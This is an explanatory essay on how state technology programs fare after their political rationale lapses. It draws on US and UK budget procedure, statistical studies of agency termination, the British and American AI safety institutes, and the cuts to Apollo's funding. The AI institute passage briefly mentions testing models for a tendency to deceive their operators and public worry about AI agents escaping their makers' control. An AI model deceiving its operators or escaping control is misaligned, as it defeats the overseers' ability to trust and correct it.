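# Durability of State Technology Programs After Their Political Rationale Expires

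## What does it mean for a program to outlast its reason for existing?

A state technology program is an organised, government-funded effort to build, study or control a particular technology. Governments have started such programs to reach the Moon, make fuel from coal, shoot down missiles and design new kinds of computer. Most began with a reason for the spending that the public and its representatives accepted at the time, such as a rival's lead or unreliable imports. That reason is the program's political rationale.

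A program's rationale can vanish quickly when a war ends, a price falls or a government loses an election. Its staff, contracts and buildings do not disappear at the same time, and neither does the law that may have established it. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied what happens to public bodies in that position. The question has new practical importance because governments have set up a group of artificial intelligence (AI) programs since 2023, and some of the politicians who founded them have already left office.

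### How governments start a program and keep it going

A government can start a program by executive decision or by statute. A president, prime minister or individual minister can create one quickly using existing staff and money, but the next holder of the office can undo that decision just as quickly. A statute, in which the legislature creates the program and sets its duties, takes longer to pass and stays in force until the legislature repeals or amends it. Codification means writing into statute a body that so far exists only by executive decision, and it appeals most to supporters who expect to lose power. A body's mandate is the set of tasks that a law, an executive order or a minister officially assigns to it.

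In the United States, Congress creates and funds programs through separate laws. The Constitution lets the Treasury pay out funds only under "Appropriations made by Law", and Congress has built a two-step procedure on that clause. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the procedure. An authorization is a law that creates a program or permits spending on it, without supplying the money. An appropriation is a separate law, normally annual, that supplies the money. Congress is supposed to pass the authorization first, but this order comes from a rule that the House adopted in 1837 and the Senate in 1850, not from the Constitution. Congress can depart from the rule, so either law can exist without the other.

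A program can run for years after its authorization lapses if Congress keeps funding it. When an annual spending bill includes money for such a program, any member of the House can object and the chair can strike the item, but the House can waive these objections in advance. Once the item becomes law, the appropriation "in effect, carries its own authorization", as the government's auditors put it, and the agency may spend the money. When Congress has not finished its regular spending bills, it passes continuing resolutions, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* describes as temporary funding. Funding a lapsed program this way is easier still, because under House precedents the ban on unauthorized spending does not cover continuing resolutions.

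Congress can also authorize a program and then give it less than the authorized sum, or nothing, even if the authorizing law specified "not less than" a certain amount. Unless another law allows it, the agency cannot make up the difference with funds meant for other purposes. Its legal duties remain in force even if it cannot carry them out, because a shortage of money alone does not repeal them. Government lawyers trace this principle to an 1886 Supreme Court decision.

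Bodies that a president creates have a weaker position. Under House rules, an executive order counts as an authorization only if it derives from a statute. However, the House accepts that a broad grant of authority to a department covers particular activities within it. A new office can therefore lawfully receive funds through its parent department even though no law requires the office to exist.

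Authorizations also differ in how long they last. In 1965 the federal budget director told Congress that, leaving aside one-time projects, about 95 percent of programs had long-term or indefinite authorization at the end of the Second World War. By 1965 about a third of the budget depended on a new authorizing law every year. Congressional committees made this change partly to gain more influence over agencies. Each expiry date gives a program's opponents a scheduled occasion to ask whether the original reason for it still holds.

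British practice gives ministers more room. A minister can set up a unit inside a department by announcing it. The AI Safety Institute began that way in November 2023, when the responsible minister presented the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) to Parliament. The money comes out of the department's budget, which the Treasury sets in a Spending Review. According to the UK government's *What is a Spending Review?*, ministers choose priorities, departments submit bids, Treasury officials test the bids for value for money, and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury settles a figure with each department's minister before the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, approves it. Parliament still votes on the funds every year, but ministers and officials make most of the decisions that matter to a small body before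 that vote.

The Treasury now sets day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets, which pay for buildings and equipment, for five. It holds a new spending review every two years. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets to 2028–29 and capital budgets to 2029–30, so the next review, due in 2027, will reconsider budgets that departments have already been given. Chancellors can also add money between reviews. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the AI institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

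An American program faces Congress every year, while a British one can often plan two or three years ahead. But the British program may have no statute behind it, in which case the ministers who can extend it can also end it without asking Parliament to repeal anything.

### Four things that can last or end separately

People who say that a program "survived" may mean that its organisation, its budget, its mandate or its work continued. The organisation is the entity itself, with a name, a staff and a place in government. The budget is the money it receives each year. The mandate is its official list of tasks. The work is what its people actually do, such as the tests they run, the machines they build and the results they publish.

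A program can keep its name, budget and legal mandate after it stops doing the work it was founded to do. Suppose a government learns that a rival is developing a very accurate clock for steering submarines without satellites. It founds a National Clock Office with sixty engineers, $30 million a year and a ministerial order to build and test a better one. Six years later the rival gives up. The office keeps its name and its building. Its budget stays at $30 million because nobody in the finance ministry has a reason to challenge it, and no minister revises the order. Meanwhile the best engineers take jobs elsewhere, the contract for the test chamber runs out, and the remaining staff organise conferences and write briefings for trade delegations. A scholar counting government bodies, an accountant and a lawyer reading the ministerial order would all consider the office alive, even though nobody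 there has tested a clock for three years.

Conversely, the work can outlast the organisation. The government could close the office and move twenty engineers and the test chamber to a naval laboratory, where they would go on building clocks.

A program can keep its formal standing while losing the ability to do its work, though real cases are seldom clear-cut. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British AI institute until US agencies had completed their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. The request interrupted a central part of the institute's work even though its staff, funding and mandate were still in place.

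### How a rationale expires

Political reasons for a program run out in several ways, and the programs of the last sixty years supply a case of each.

- The program reaches its goal. Apollo put astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, ahead of the Soviet Union.
- The threat disappears. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence program of the 1980s, lost its main adversary when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.
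- Another method overtakes the program's own. Japan's Fifth Generation project built specialised computers for logical reasoning while ordinary commercial machines were catching up with them.
- The crisis passes. The United States created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to replace scarce foreign oil, and oil then became cheap.
- The sponsors lose office. The US AI Safety Institute began under President Joe Biden and passed to Donald Trump's administration in January 2025.

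Some of these events are more informative than others. A Moon landing is public, so nobody can argue afterwards that the original task remains undone. A change of government reveals very little about whether the danger that worried the previous government was real. So it helps to distinguish the underlying need from the rationale, which is the reason politicians and the public accept. The rationale can lapse while the need persists or even grows, and it can later return, sometimes under another name.

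Over the years, a program gathers a constituency, meaning the firms, regions, professions or users who gain from it and will defend it even after its original rationale is gone. A contractor with a thousand employees on a project has a reason to want it continued that is unrelated to the rival or crisis that started it.

### What can happen next

Six outcomes cover most cases. They affect the four parts of a program differently, and the entries below give the usual pattern.

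| Outcome | Organisation | Budget | Mandate | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Ends | Ends | Ends | Stops, or moves elsewhere |
| Budget cut | Continues | Shrinks | Unchanged | Shrinks, sometimes to almost nothing |
| Absorption into another body | Ends as a separate entity | Merges with the new parent's | Passes to the parent, often narrower | Often continues |
| Renaming | Continues under a new name | Often unchanged | May change or not | May change or not |
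| Mission change, a new purpose in place of the old | Continues | Often continues | Replaced | Shifts gradually |
| Planned completion | Winds up or takes on a new task | Falls on schedule | Fulfilled | Finished |

Scholars who measure how long public bodies last disagree about whether a body or program that is renamed or absorbed into another has been terminated, so their survival figures differ. Renaming is particularly hard for outsiders to interpret, because the purpose may have changed completely or not at all.

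None of these outcomes is a failure in itself. A program that finishes its task and closes has done what its founders asked, and a program set up to relieve a shortage has little claim on public money once the shortage is over. Research that shows a method is a dead end still gives the government useful knowledge. Survival can be the worse result, as with the hypothetical clock office, which spends $30 million a year on conferences.

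A serious argument for keeping such a program is that expert teams take years to assemble, and when they scatter, the equipment and much of the unwritten knowledge go with them. If the need returns, the government has to pay to rebuild what it had. This argument is strong when the danger recurs or is still developing, and weak when the goal was a single achievement. It is also a better reason to continue the work than to preserve the organisation, because transferring the team intact avoids most of the loss.

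### The AI programs now facing the question

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to compel companies. The British government founded the first in November 2023, a year after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT. The responsible minister, Michelle Donelan, called that release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States into a space race. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. The institute would evaluate models, for instance for their usefulness in planning a cyber attack or their tendency to deceive their operators, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers on a voluntary basis. Under its mandate, it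 is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and has no responsibility for decisions to release one. The United States set up its own institute under Biden, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain, including France and Japan.

The durability of the British and American AI safety institutes is in question partly because they depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or disclosure of incidents. The institutes' sponsors have also left office. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the British institute, left in 2024, and his successor Keir Starmer left in 2026. Both institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. The British one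 is now the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026) described CAISSI as having $10 million a year, no permanent leader and a halt on publishing its research, at a time of growing public anxiety about AI agents outside their makers' control. In the American case, the political rationale seems to have weakened while the need seems to have grown.

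Legislators in both countries are considering firmer legal foundations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. These proposals would go beyond codifying the present center because they would add powers it lacks, including the power to block dangerous models. In Britain, the government proposed a clause in October 2026 that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

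A public compute program gives researchers, public bodies or domestic firms access to government-provided AI chips or supercomputers. Few universities can afford enough of this hardware to train or study large models on their own. In September 2023 the British government announced the supercomputer Isambard-AI as its AI Research Resource and expected it to rank among Europe's most powerful machines built for AI. Such a program has no authority over the AI industry, so it cannot force a chip maker to sell or a company to share its machines, and it can offer only what its budget has bought.

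A government pays for much of a supercomputer at the start, so a later cabinet saves little by switching it off, but newer chips outclass the machine within a few years. The program's durability is therefore better judged by whether the government buys a replacement. If ministers keep the center open without buying one, the organisation and its mandate continue, but researchers who need the fastest hardware gradually leave for places that have it.

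## How often do governments end the bodies and programs they create?

Until the 1970s most political scientists assumed that governments rarely end the bodies and programs they create. Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that a bureau becomes less likely to die as it ages, because it has had more time to win supporters. Counts made since then disagree widely. One puts the share of US federal agencies that ended over fifty years at 15 percent, and another puts it at 59 percent over a similar period. Most of the gap comes from which agencies the researchers included and what they counted as an ending.

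### Comparing two lists

The best-known early count is Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of the 175 agencies he listed within US executive departments in 1923, 27 had disappeared by 1973. That is about 15 percent over fifty years, or an average of about 0.3 percent a year.

Kaufman's comparison of agency lists from two dates misses any agency created and closed between them. An office founded in 1933 and closed in 1943, for example, would be on neither list. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) raised this objection and added that Kaufman looked only at cabinet departments, whose agencies may be safer than independent ones. Kaufman himself had acknowledged that his selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity" (quoted in Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010, *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*).

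Boin and colleagues traced 63 US federal bodies created between 1933 and 1936, during the Great Depression. About 54 percent lasted twelve years or less. Kaufman's comparison misses these bodies because they opened after his first list and closed well before his second. Only 16 of the 63 still existed in 2007. Most either closed within five years (19) or lasted at least fifty (20).

Eight of these New Deal bodies were created to provide relief, and they lasted about eight years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. The sample is small, but this is the closest the statistics come to showing what happens to a body after its crisis passes. Some 83 percent of the bodies that ended did so while the Democrats, who had founded them, held both the presidency and Congress, and most were gone before Republicans had a chance to close them.

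### Following every agency from its creation

Lewis avoided the problem of the two lists by tracking each agency from its creation. He used the appendix of abolished agencies in the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of the federal government, to compile a list of 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, with their start dates and any end dates. By the end of 1997, 251 of them no longer existed. His article gives the share as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, Wilson Quarterly's magazine summary of the research.

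Lewis treated each year of each agency's life as a separate observation, about 6,500 in all, and estimated how an agency's risk of ending varied with that year's politics. The risk was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress as when the parties shared control. A new majority in the House made little clear difference by itself. A switch from full control by one party to full control by the other more than tripled the risk.

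Lewis concludes that political turnover is one of the primary causes of termination. His estimates control for unemployment, war and several features of the agencies, including whether they had a basis in statute. Agencies that did had roughly half the risk of termination. These estimates are correlations, and he could not observe why any particular agency closed. The New Deal record qualifies his conclusion, because politicians also closed large numbers of bodies that their own party had founded.

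### What counts as a death

Kaufman defined survival broadly, counting an agency as the same organisation even if its name or tasks changed. Lewis also counted an agency as surviving if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger body. But he counted it as dead if its name, location and function all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on. His total of dead agencies therefore counts a drastic reorganisation the same as a complete shutdown.

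The Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service would both be counted as terminated organisations, but the results for their work and staff were nearly opposite. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress targeted the Interior Department's science agencies. It abolished the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. The National Biological Service also ceased to exist as a separate body, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey, which survived the year intact.

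Transfers of the second kind are common. Lewis notes that when Congress abolishes an agency, its functions usually pass to another one. Congress also ended the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. War had one of the largest effects in Lewis's estimates. It made an agency about two and a half times as likely to end, which he attributes to presidents reorganising agencies to mobilise. Few of those agencies can have ended because the government had lost interest in their work.

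A different definition could also raise the figure. Lewis points out that some agencies in his data changed their mission so much that they became fundamentally different bodies, but he counted them as surviving. So 59 percent is a reasonable estimate of how often a federal organisation loses its separate identity within about fifty years, but a poor guide to how often the government stops doing something.

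### Risk year by year

To find when agencies are most at risk, researchers use the hazard rate, the chance that a body that still exists at the start of a year is ended or altered during that year. The share of agencies that have closed by a certain date does not show this. If a government founds 100 offices, 40 close within ten years, and three more close in the eleventh, the hazard rate for the eleventh year is three out of the remaining 60, or 5 percent.

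In symbols, if *G(t)* is the chance that a body has ended by age *t*, and *g(t)* is the speed at which that chance is rising, then the hazard rate is

*h(t) = g(t) / [1 − G(t)]*.

The simplest possibility is that an organization's risk of disappearing does not depend on its age. In *The mortality of companies*, West, Bettencourt and Daepp found roughly this pattern among more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half the companies disappeared within a decade, which corresponds to a constant risk of 6.7 percent a year. At that rate, a quarter would remain after twenty years.

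Glor (2013) collected 33 published studies of organisational mortality. Among those that passed the screening, the US federal government had the highest average death rates, although Glor had expected private firms to. Definitions probably explain part of this result, because counting reorganisations as deaths raises the rate for any government that reorganises often.

### Why politicians wait before closing an agency

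Downs's theory implies that an agency is most at risk of being ended just after it is created and becomes steadily safer. A rival theory, in which politicians design agencies to protect their policies, implies that an agency is safest at first, while the coalition that created it is still in power, and becomes more exposed as that coalition breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed instead that the risk first rises and then falls.

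Carpenter and Lewis start from the premise that nobody can tell in advance how often a new agency will botch its work or defy its sponsors. Evidence is rare and usually comes from a scandal or a disaster. They treat these events as a Poisson process, the standard model of events that occur at random around some average rate. Each agency has its own rate of trouble, which politicians can estimate only from the trouble they have seen so far.

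Closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse. A sensible politician therefore waits until the expected losses from keeping it exceed the cost of closing it by some margin, since another year might bring better information. Few agencies can reach that threshold in their first year, because little has had time to go wrong. The risk of closure then rises as problems at the bad agencies become apparent. Eventually it falls, because the worst agencies have been closed and most of the rest have too few problems ever to reach the threshold.

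Carpenter and Lewis tested whether an agency's risk of being ended rises and then falls as it ages. They used a cleaned version of Lewis's data that excluded agencies explicitly created as temporary. Of the 398 agencies, 227 (57 percent) had ended by 1997. The risk did rise and then fall, and in the simplest graph of the data it peaked about five years after an agency's creation.

The year in which the risk of closure peaks is less certain than the overall pattern of rising and then falling risk. The study's more elaborate models put the peak anywhere from five to twelve years, and its conclusion gives twelve as the best estimate. When each year was estimated separately, the risks in years two and five were statistically indistinguishable. The odds of closure were about twice as high in year five as in year one, but with this many agencies that difference is only borderline significant. It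 is safe to say that American agencies face the greatest risk of closure during roughly their first dozen years, but the evidence that the risk is low in the first year is weaker.

The explanation is also partly untested. If politicians close agencies because they learn bad things about them, closures should follow scandals and visible failures. Carpenter and Lewis made that prediction but left it to others to collect the data on hearings and press reports needed to test it. They did control for changes of party, so turnover among politicians a few years after an agency's founding is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

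### Deficits protect agencies

Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to end when the government's budget deficit was high, even though politicians almost always justify closures as a way to save money. They estimate that an agency would be more than 15 percentage points more likely to last 50 years if the government always ran a large deficit than if it always ran a surplus.

Closing an agency can save little money because the government has to pay severance and relocation costs, and sometimes has to win over the agency's supporters with spending elsewhere. Most of the agency's duties also continue, because the laws that impose them are still in force. When Republicans wanted to abolish the Department of Energy in 1996, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that the overwhelming majority of its programs would carry on under other names. She cited a Congressional Budget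 Office study of a Reagan-era proposal, which had found savings of only $3.5 million, all from eliminating the secretary's office and staff.

The deficit result may have another explanation. In prosperous years a government may create large new agencies that absorb several older ones, as the Drug Enforcement Administration absorbed four law-enforcement agencies. Such mergers would raise the number of endings in surplus years even if nobody were trying to save money. When Carpenter and Lewis allowed for the number of new agencies each year, the effect of the deficit shrank, and in one of their three models it was no longer statistically significant. The finding that tight budgets do not speed up closures holds either way.

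Divided government had a clearer effect. An agency's risk of being closed at any given time was over 60 percent higher when the same party controlled Congress and the presidency. Closing an agency requires agreement between the two branches, so its defenders can prevent it by controlling either one.

### Programs as distinct from agencies

An agency may run dozens of programs, and Congress can end a program while leaving the agency in place. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell therefore followed programs instead of agencies, using federal domestic programs that began between 1971 and 2003. They found that changes in the partisan make-up of Congress strongly affected how long a program lasted and how much money it received. For agencies, Lewis had found that a new House majority mattered mainly as part of a wider political swing. The difference makes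 sense, since Congress sets program funding every year but seldom considers whether to keep a whole agency.

The political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised their result in a conversation published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. He said that a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of "mutating or dying" in each of the first ten years after enactment. The yearly risk is lower for programs that survive that decade. He thinks people believe government programs are immortal because they look only at the survivors, such as Social Security.

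A yearly risk of 4.5 percent sounds small, but it accumulates. Each year 95.5 percent of the remaining programs come through untouched, so the share still untouched after ten years is

0.955¹⁰ ≈ 0.63.

At a constant risk of 4.5 percent a year, about 63 percent of programs would remain untouched after ten years. This is higher than the 55 percent left by subtracting 4.5 ten times, because each year's losses come out of a smaller group. At 4 percent the share would be 66 percent, and at 5 percent it would be 60. If the risk halved to 2.25 percent after the first ten years, a figure chosen only for illustration, about half of the original programs would remain untouched after twenty years.

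Within a decade, 37 percent of new programs have ended or changed. This figure combines the two outcomes, and a program that Congress rewrites may be healthier than before. For a government official deciding whether to build a career in a new program, the chance that it disappears completely is therefore lower than 37 percent, but the combined figure doesn't show how much lower.

### Britain, where a government can close things more easily

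A British government with a majority in Parliament faces no separately elected president and only a weak second chamber, so if American agencies are at risk whenever their opponents take power, British agencies should be at greater risk. Two studies tested this prediction on different kinds of public bodies and reached different conclusions.

Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, examined 723 arm's-length bodies (public bodies that operate at some distance from ministers), ranging from major regulators to small advisory committees. Between 1985 and 2008, 420 of them ended, at a median age of ten years. A body's risk of ending did not depend on how far the current government was politically from the one that had founded it. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero, in a period that included the change from Conservative to Labour rule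 in 1997.

Greasley and Hanretty had expected a large effect and offered several explanations for not finding one. British governments may not build their political preferences into new bodies the way American governments do. The two big parties may also avoid abolishing each other's bodies because each expects to lose office again and fears retaliation. Or the bodies may adjust to a new government well enough that ministers have no reason to abolish them.

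Bodies ran a higher risk of abolition under right-wing governments when public debt was at ordinary levels, but left-wing governments reacted more strongly to rising debt. Regulators ran about half the risk of bodies that represented interest groups such as consumers. Greasley and Hanretty attribute this difference to credibility, since investors lose confidence in a government's promises if it abolishes the regulator that was supposed to keep them.

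James and colleagues (2015), in *The Politics of Agency Death*, found much stronger effects of political change. They studied executive agencies, which carry out government services under a minister's department and which Greasley and Hanretty had left out. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to terminate agencies that earlier ministers had created, particularly those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were not at greater risk, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on budget appropriations were somewhat safer.

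The two results are compatible. Ministers control executive agencies directly, so a new minister can make a mark by replacing one, even if the same party is still in power. An arm's-length body exists to show that ministers are keeping their distance, so abolishing it is politically damaging. If the individual minister matters more than the party, party change is a poor measure of turnover in Britain, where ministers may change every year or two.

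### Putting the counts side by side

The studies cover different spans of time, so the shares of bodies that ended are not comparable. A fairer measure is the number of endings divided by the total years of existence observed across all bodies. The last column of this table gives that rate for three of the studies. For Kaufman, it gives the steady yearly loss that would produce his 15 percent.

| Study | Bodies | Period | Share ended | Average ending each year |
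|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 US agencies in executive departments | 1923–1973 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies | 1946–1997 | 59% | 3.8% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 US New Deal bodies | 1933–2007 | 75% | 2.5% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 UK arm's-length bodies | 1985–2008 | 58% | 7.4% |

Kaufman's figure is lower than the others by a factor of eight or more, mainly because his data miss short-lived agencies and he favoured long-established departments. The British rate is the highest partly because Greasley and Hanretty counted mergers, splits, replacements and sales to private owners as endings. They counted the Apple and Pear Research Council as terminated when it closed in 2003, even though another public body took over its work for growers. The highest-risk bodies in their data were state companies that the government had created for privatisation, such as the Eastern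 Electricity Board plc, which lasted one year.

An average rate hides how risk changes with age, as the New Deal row shows. The rate in that row is low because the 16 survivors, each more than seventy years old in 2007, account for about three-fifths of all the years observed. The annual risk was several times higher than 2.5 percent for a new body in 1935 and close to zero for an old one in 1995. For a recently founded body of unknown quality, between 4 and 7 percent a year is a reasonable starting estimate, provided that "ending" includes being merged or rebuilt.

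### What the counts leave out

These data cover technology programs poorly. Lewis excluded purely advisory bodies, as well as research institutions such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA. His list includes defence agencies large enough for the government directory, but not the missiles and aircraft they develop, because those are not organisations. Berry and colleagues looked only at domestic programs, so their data include no weapons projects.

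General termination rates for agencies are a poor guide to one-off projects, such as a moonshot or a single large machine, because they come mostly from bodies with no planned end. They also don't show what happens to projects within an agency. NASA has existed since 1958, so a count of agencies records it as surviving every year since, regardless of what happened to its projects. Lewis found that agencies set up as temporary had nearly four times the risk of termination of others, as expected, and Carpenter and Lewis excluded them for that reason.

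Carpenter and Lewis also excluded agencies that lost their effectiveness through budget cuts, counting only formal terminations. They argued that such cases are rare and that deep cuts often come before a formal closure. That may be true of whole agencies, but it is much less certain for programs within them, because Congress can keep a program in law while giving it almost no money.

The most important gap in these studies is that none tracked whether the original political rationale for a body still held in the year it closed, or in the years it stayed open. Greasley and Hanretty did record why governments had set up each body, but they treated that reason as fixed from its founding. The statistics therefore cannot be used to tell whether a body had outlived its purpose, and that question has to be settled case by case.

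## Why did Apollo's money fall before the first landing?

NASA, the American space agency, landed twelve astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972 in its Apollo program. NASA's budget peaked in fiscal 1965, and by the first landing in July 1969 it had fallen by about two-fifths after inflation. Some of the drop was normal, because developing a rocket and spacecraft costs more than flying them. The rest happened because President Lyndon Johnson, Congress and President Richard Nixon chose to fund very little beyond the landing itself.

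### Kennedy's reason for going

President John F. Kennedy set the goal of a landing within the decade in May 1961, a month after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit. Historians can check his motives because he taped a White House meeting on 21 November 1962, where he and his advisers discussed whether to ask Congress for roughly $400 million more. The money might have moved the first landing from October to May 1967, but James Webb, NASA's administrator, doubted that it would save much time. Kennedy asked whether the landing was the agency's top priority, and Webb said it was one of several.

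Kennedy disagreed sharply. According to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, he called the program "in a sense a race" and said the Soviet Union had "made this a test of the system". He told Webb, "I'm not that interested in space". He thought only beating the Soviets after starting behind them could justify spending that would "wreck our budget".

Webb wanted a broader aim, preeminence in space, that would cover science and technology as well as the landing. He warned that he would lose supporters in industry and the universities if the landing took priority over everything else. Preeminence has no fixed end point, so a program built on it might have had a claim to money after 1969. But Kennedy did not believe preeminence could justify spending five or six billion dollars a year while other programs were "starving to death".

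Kennedy also looked for ways out of the race. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* recounts that he suggested a joint lunar mission to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ten days after announcing the goal, and proposed one again at the United Nations in September 1963. Khrushchev showed little interest, and the idea died soon after Kennedy's assassination that November. In another 1963 recording, released by the JFK Library (2011), Kennedy worried that without a military use the program would "look like a stunt". The joint offers make sense if he valued a Moon landing mainly for its effect on relations with the Soviet Union. That rationale weakens when relations improve or one side is plainly ahead.

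### The budget year by year

The table covers all of NASA. Apollo and its related programs accounted for about three-fifths of the agency's spending from 1960 to 1973. The current-dollar figures come from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*, and the other two columns follow The Planetary Society's *Historical NASA Budget Dataset*, which adjusts for inflation with an index designed for aerospace projects.

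| Fiscal year | Budget ($ billion) | In 2025 dollars ($ billion) | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.96 | 14.9 | 0.8% |
| 1962 | 1.83 | 27.1 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 3.67 | 52.8 | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 5.10 | 70.1 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5.25 | 69.8 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5.18 | 64.9 | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 4.97 | 59.4 | 3.5% |
| 1968 | 4.59 | 52.0 | 2.7% |
| 1969 | 3.99 | 42.9 | 2.3% |
| 1970 | 3.75 | 37.6 | 1.9% |
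| 1971 | 3.31 | 31.3 | 1.6% |
| 1972 | 3.31 | 29.6 | 1.5% |
| 1973 | 3.41 | 28.8 | 1.4% |
| 1974 | 3.04 | 24.0 | 1.2% |
| 1975 | 3.23 | 23.0 | 1.0% |

The fiscal year then began in July, so the first landing came three weeks into fiscal 1970. Inflation caused much of the later decline in NASA's funding. Congress gave NASA nearly the same number of dollars each year between 1971 and 1975, but their buying power dropped by about a quarter.

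Logsdon (2014), in *Lessons from the Past*, prefers to compare NASA's budget with the non-defence spending that Congress sets every year, because NASA competes for that money. NASA's share of that spending was 19 percent in 1966, just over 8 percent when Nixon took office in January 1969, and about 6 percent by mid-1973.

The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts Apollo's cost at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Adding the Gemini flights and robotic probes that prepared for Apollo brings the total to $338 billion. Webb had first told Congress to expect a cost of $20 billion to $40 billion, and Apollo stayed within that range.

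### What the cuts hit

Spending on Apollo peaked early, in 1966, as it would have in any well-run project of this kind. Engineers need the most money while designing and testing hardware, and costs decline as the work moves to production and flight. The Planetary Society credits the early funding with helping Apollo succeed and notes that few later NASA programs had it. The fall in Apollo's budget in 1967 is therefore weak evidence that politicians had lost interest in the landing.

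Cuts to the projects meant to follow Apollo are better evidence. In a growing program, new work takes up the money that finished work releases. NASA had such projects ready: Apollo Applications, which would use Apollo hardware for a laboratory in Earth orbit; an unmanned Mars mission called Voyager; and a nuclear rocket engine. *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch site, gives the figures. For fiscal 1968 Congress cut Apollo Applications from $454.7 million to $253 million and eliminated Voyager, while Apollo lost less than 2 percent. For fiscal 1969 the Johnson administration asked for $439.6 million for Apollo Applications, which ended up with $150 million. Apollo received all but $14 million of the $2.039 billion requested.

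Johnson also had to pay for the Vietnam War and for domestic programs that voters had backed, including Medicare and the War on Poverty. By 1968 the war cost $2 billion a month, according to *Years of Uncertainty, 1967-1969*, a chapter of the history of the orbital laboratory later named Skylab. The deficit forecast for fiscal 1968 had risen from $8.1 billion to as much as $29 billion, and Johnson did not resist when Congress cut $517 million from NASA's $5.1 billion request for that year. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, quotes him as saying that the country would have to "distinguish between the necessary and the desirable".

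Apollo was considered necessary, though not by everyone. In 1966, Johnson's budget director, Charles Schultze, urged him to delay the landing until the 1970s and cancel the projects planned to follow it, according to The Space Review. Johnson refused. Schultze tried again in 1967, arguing that NASA would probably miss the deadline. Kennedy had publicly promised a date before he was killed, and that promise seems to have protected Apollo better than any calculation of its benefits could have.

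Confidence that the United States would win the race also mattered, but its effect is harder to date. In 1965 fear of losing still helped NASA. *Apollo Applications*, another chapter of the Skylab history, credits two Soviet feats, a three-man flight and the first spacewalk, with helping the agency's budget through Congress almost intact. *Moonport* names the easing of tension with the Soviet Union as probably the biggest reason for Apollo's decline. That explanation fits the years after the landing, when the two governments were planning a joint flight. It fits the cuts of 1966 to 1968 less well, because the Soviets had not yet lost the race and the Vietnam War was already draining the budget.

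### Closing down the Moon program

Almost a year before the first landing, Webb made the decision that most limited lunar exploration. NASA had ordered fifteen Saturn V rockets, the only vehicle that could carry a crew to the Moon, and had kept the option of ordering a second batch. On 1 August 1968, before any crew had flown on a Saturn V, he refused to fund parts with long delivery times for any more of the rockets. NASA's *50 Years Ago* article series describes this as essentially shutting the assembly line.

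In September 1969 a panel under Vice President Spiro Agnew gave Nixon three options for what should follow Apollo. The most ambitious would have more than doubled NASA's budget by 1980 and sent people to Mars in the 1980s. Agnew and Thomas Paine, Webb's successor at NASA, recommended the middle option, which held the budget steady for a few years and put off Mars until about 1986, but Nixon accepted none of the three.

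Paine cancelled Apollo 20 on 4 January 1970 because NASA needed the mission's Saturn V to launch Skylab. The same month he suspended Saturn V production indefinitely, which made Webb's refusal formal policy.

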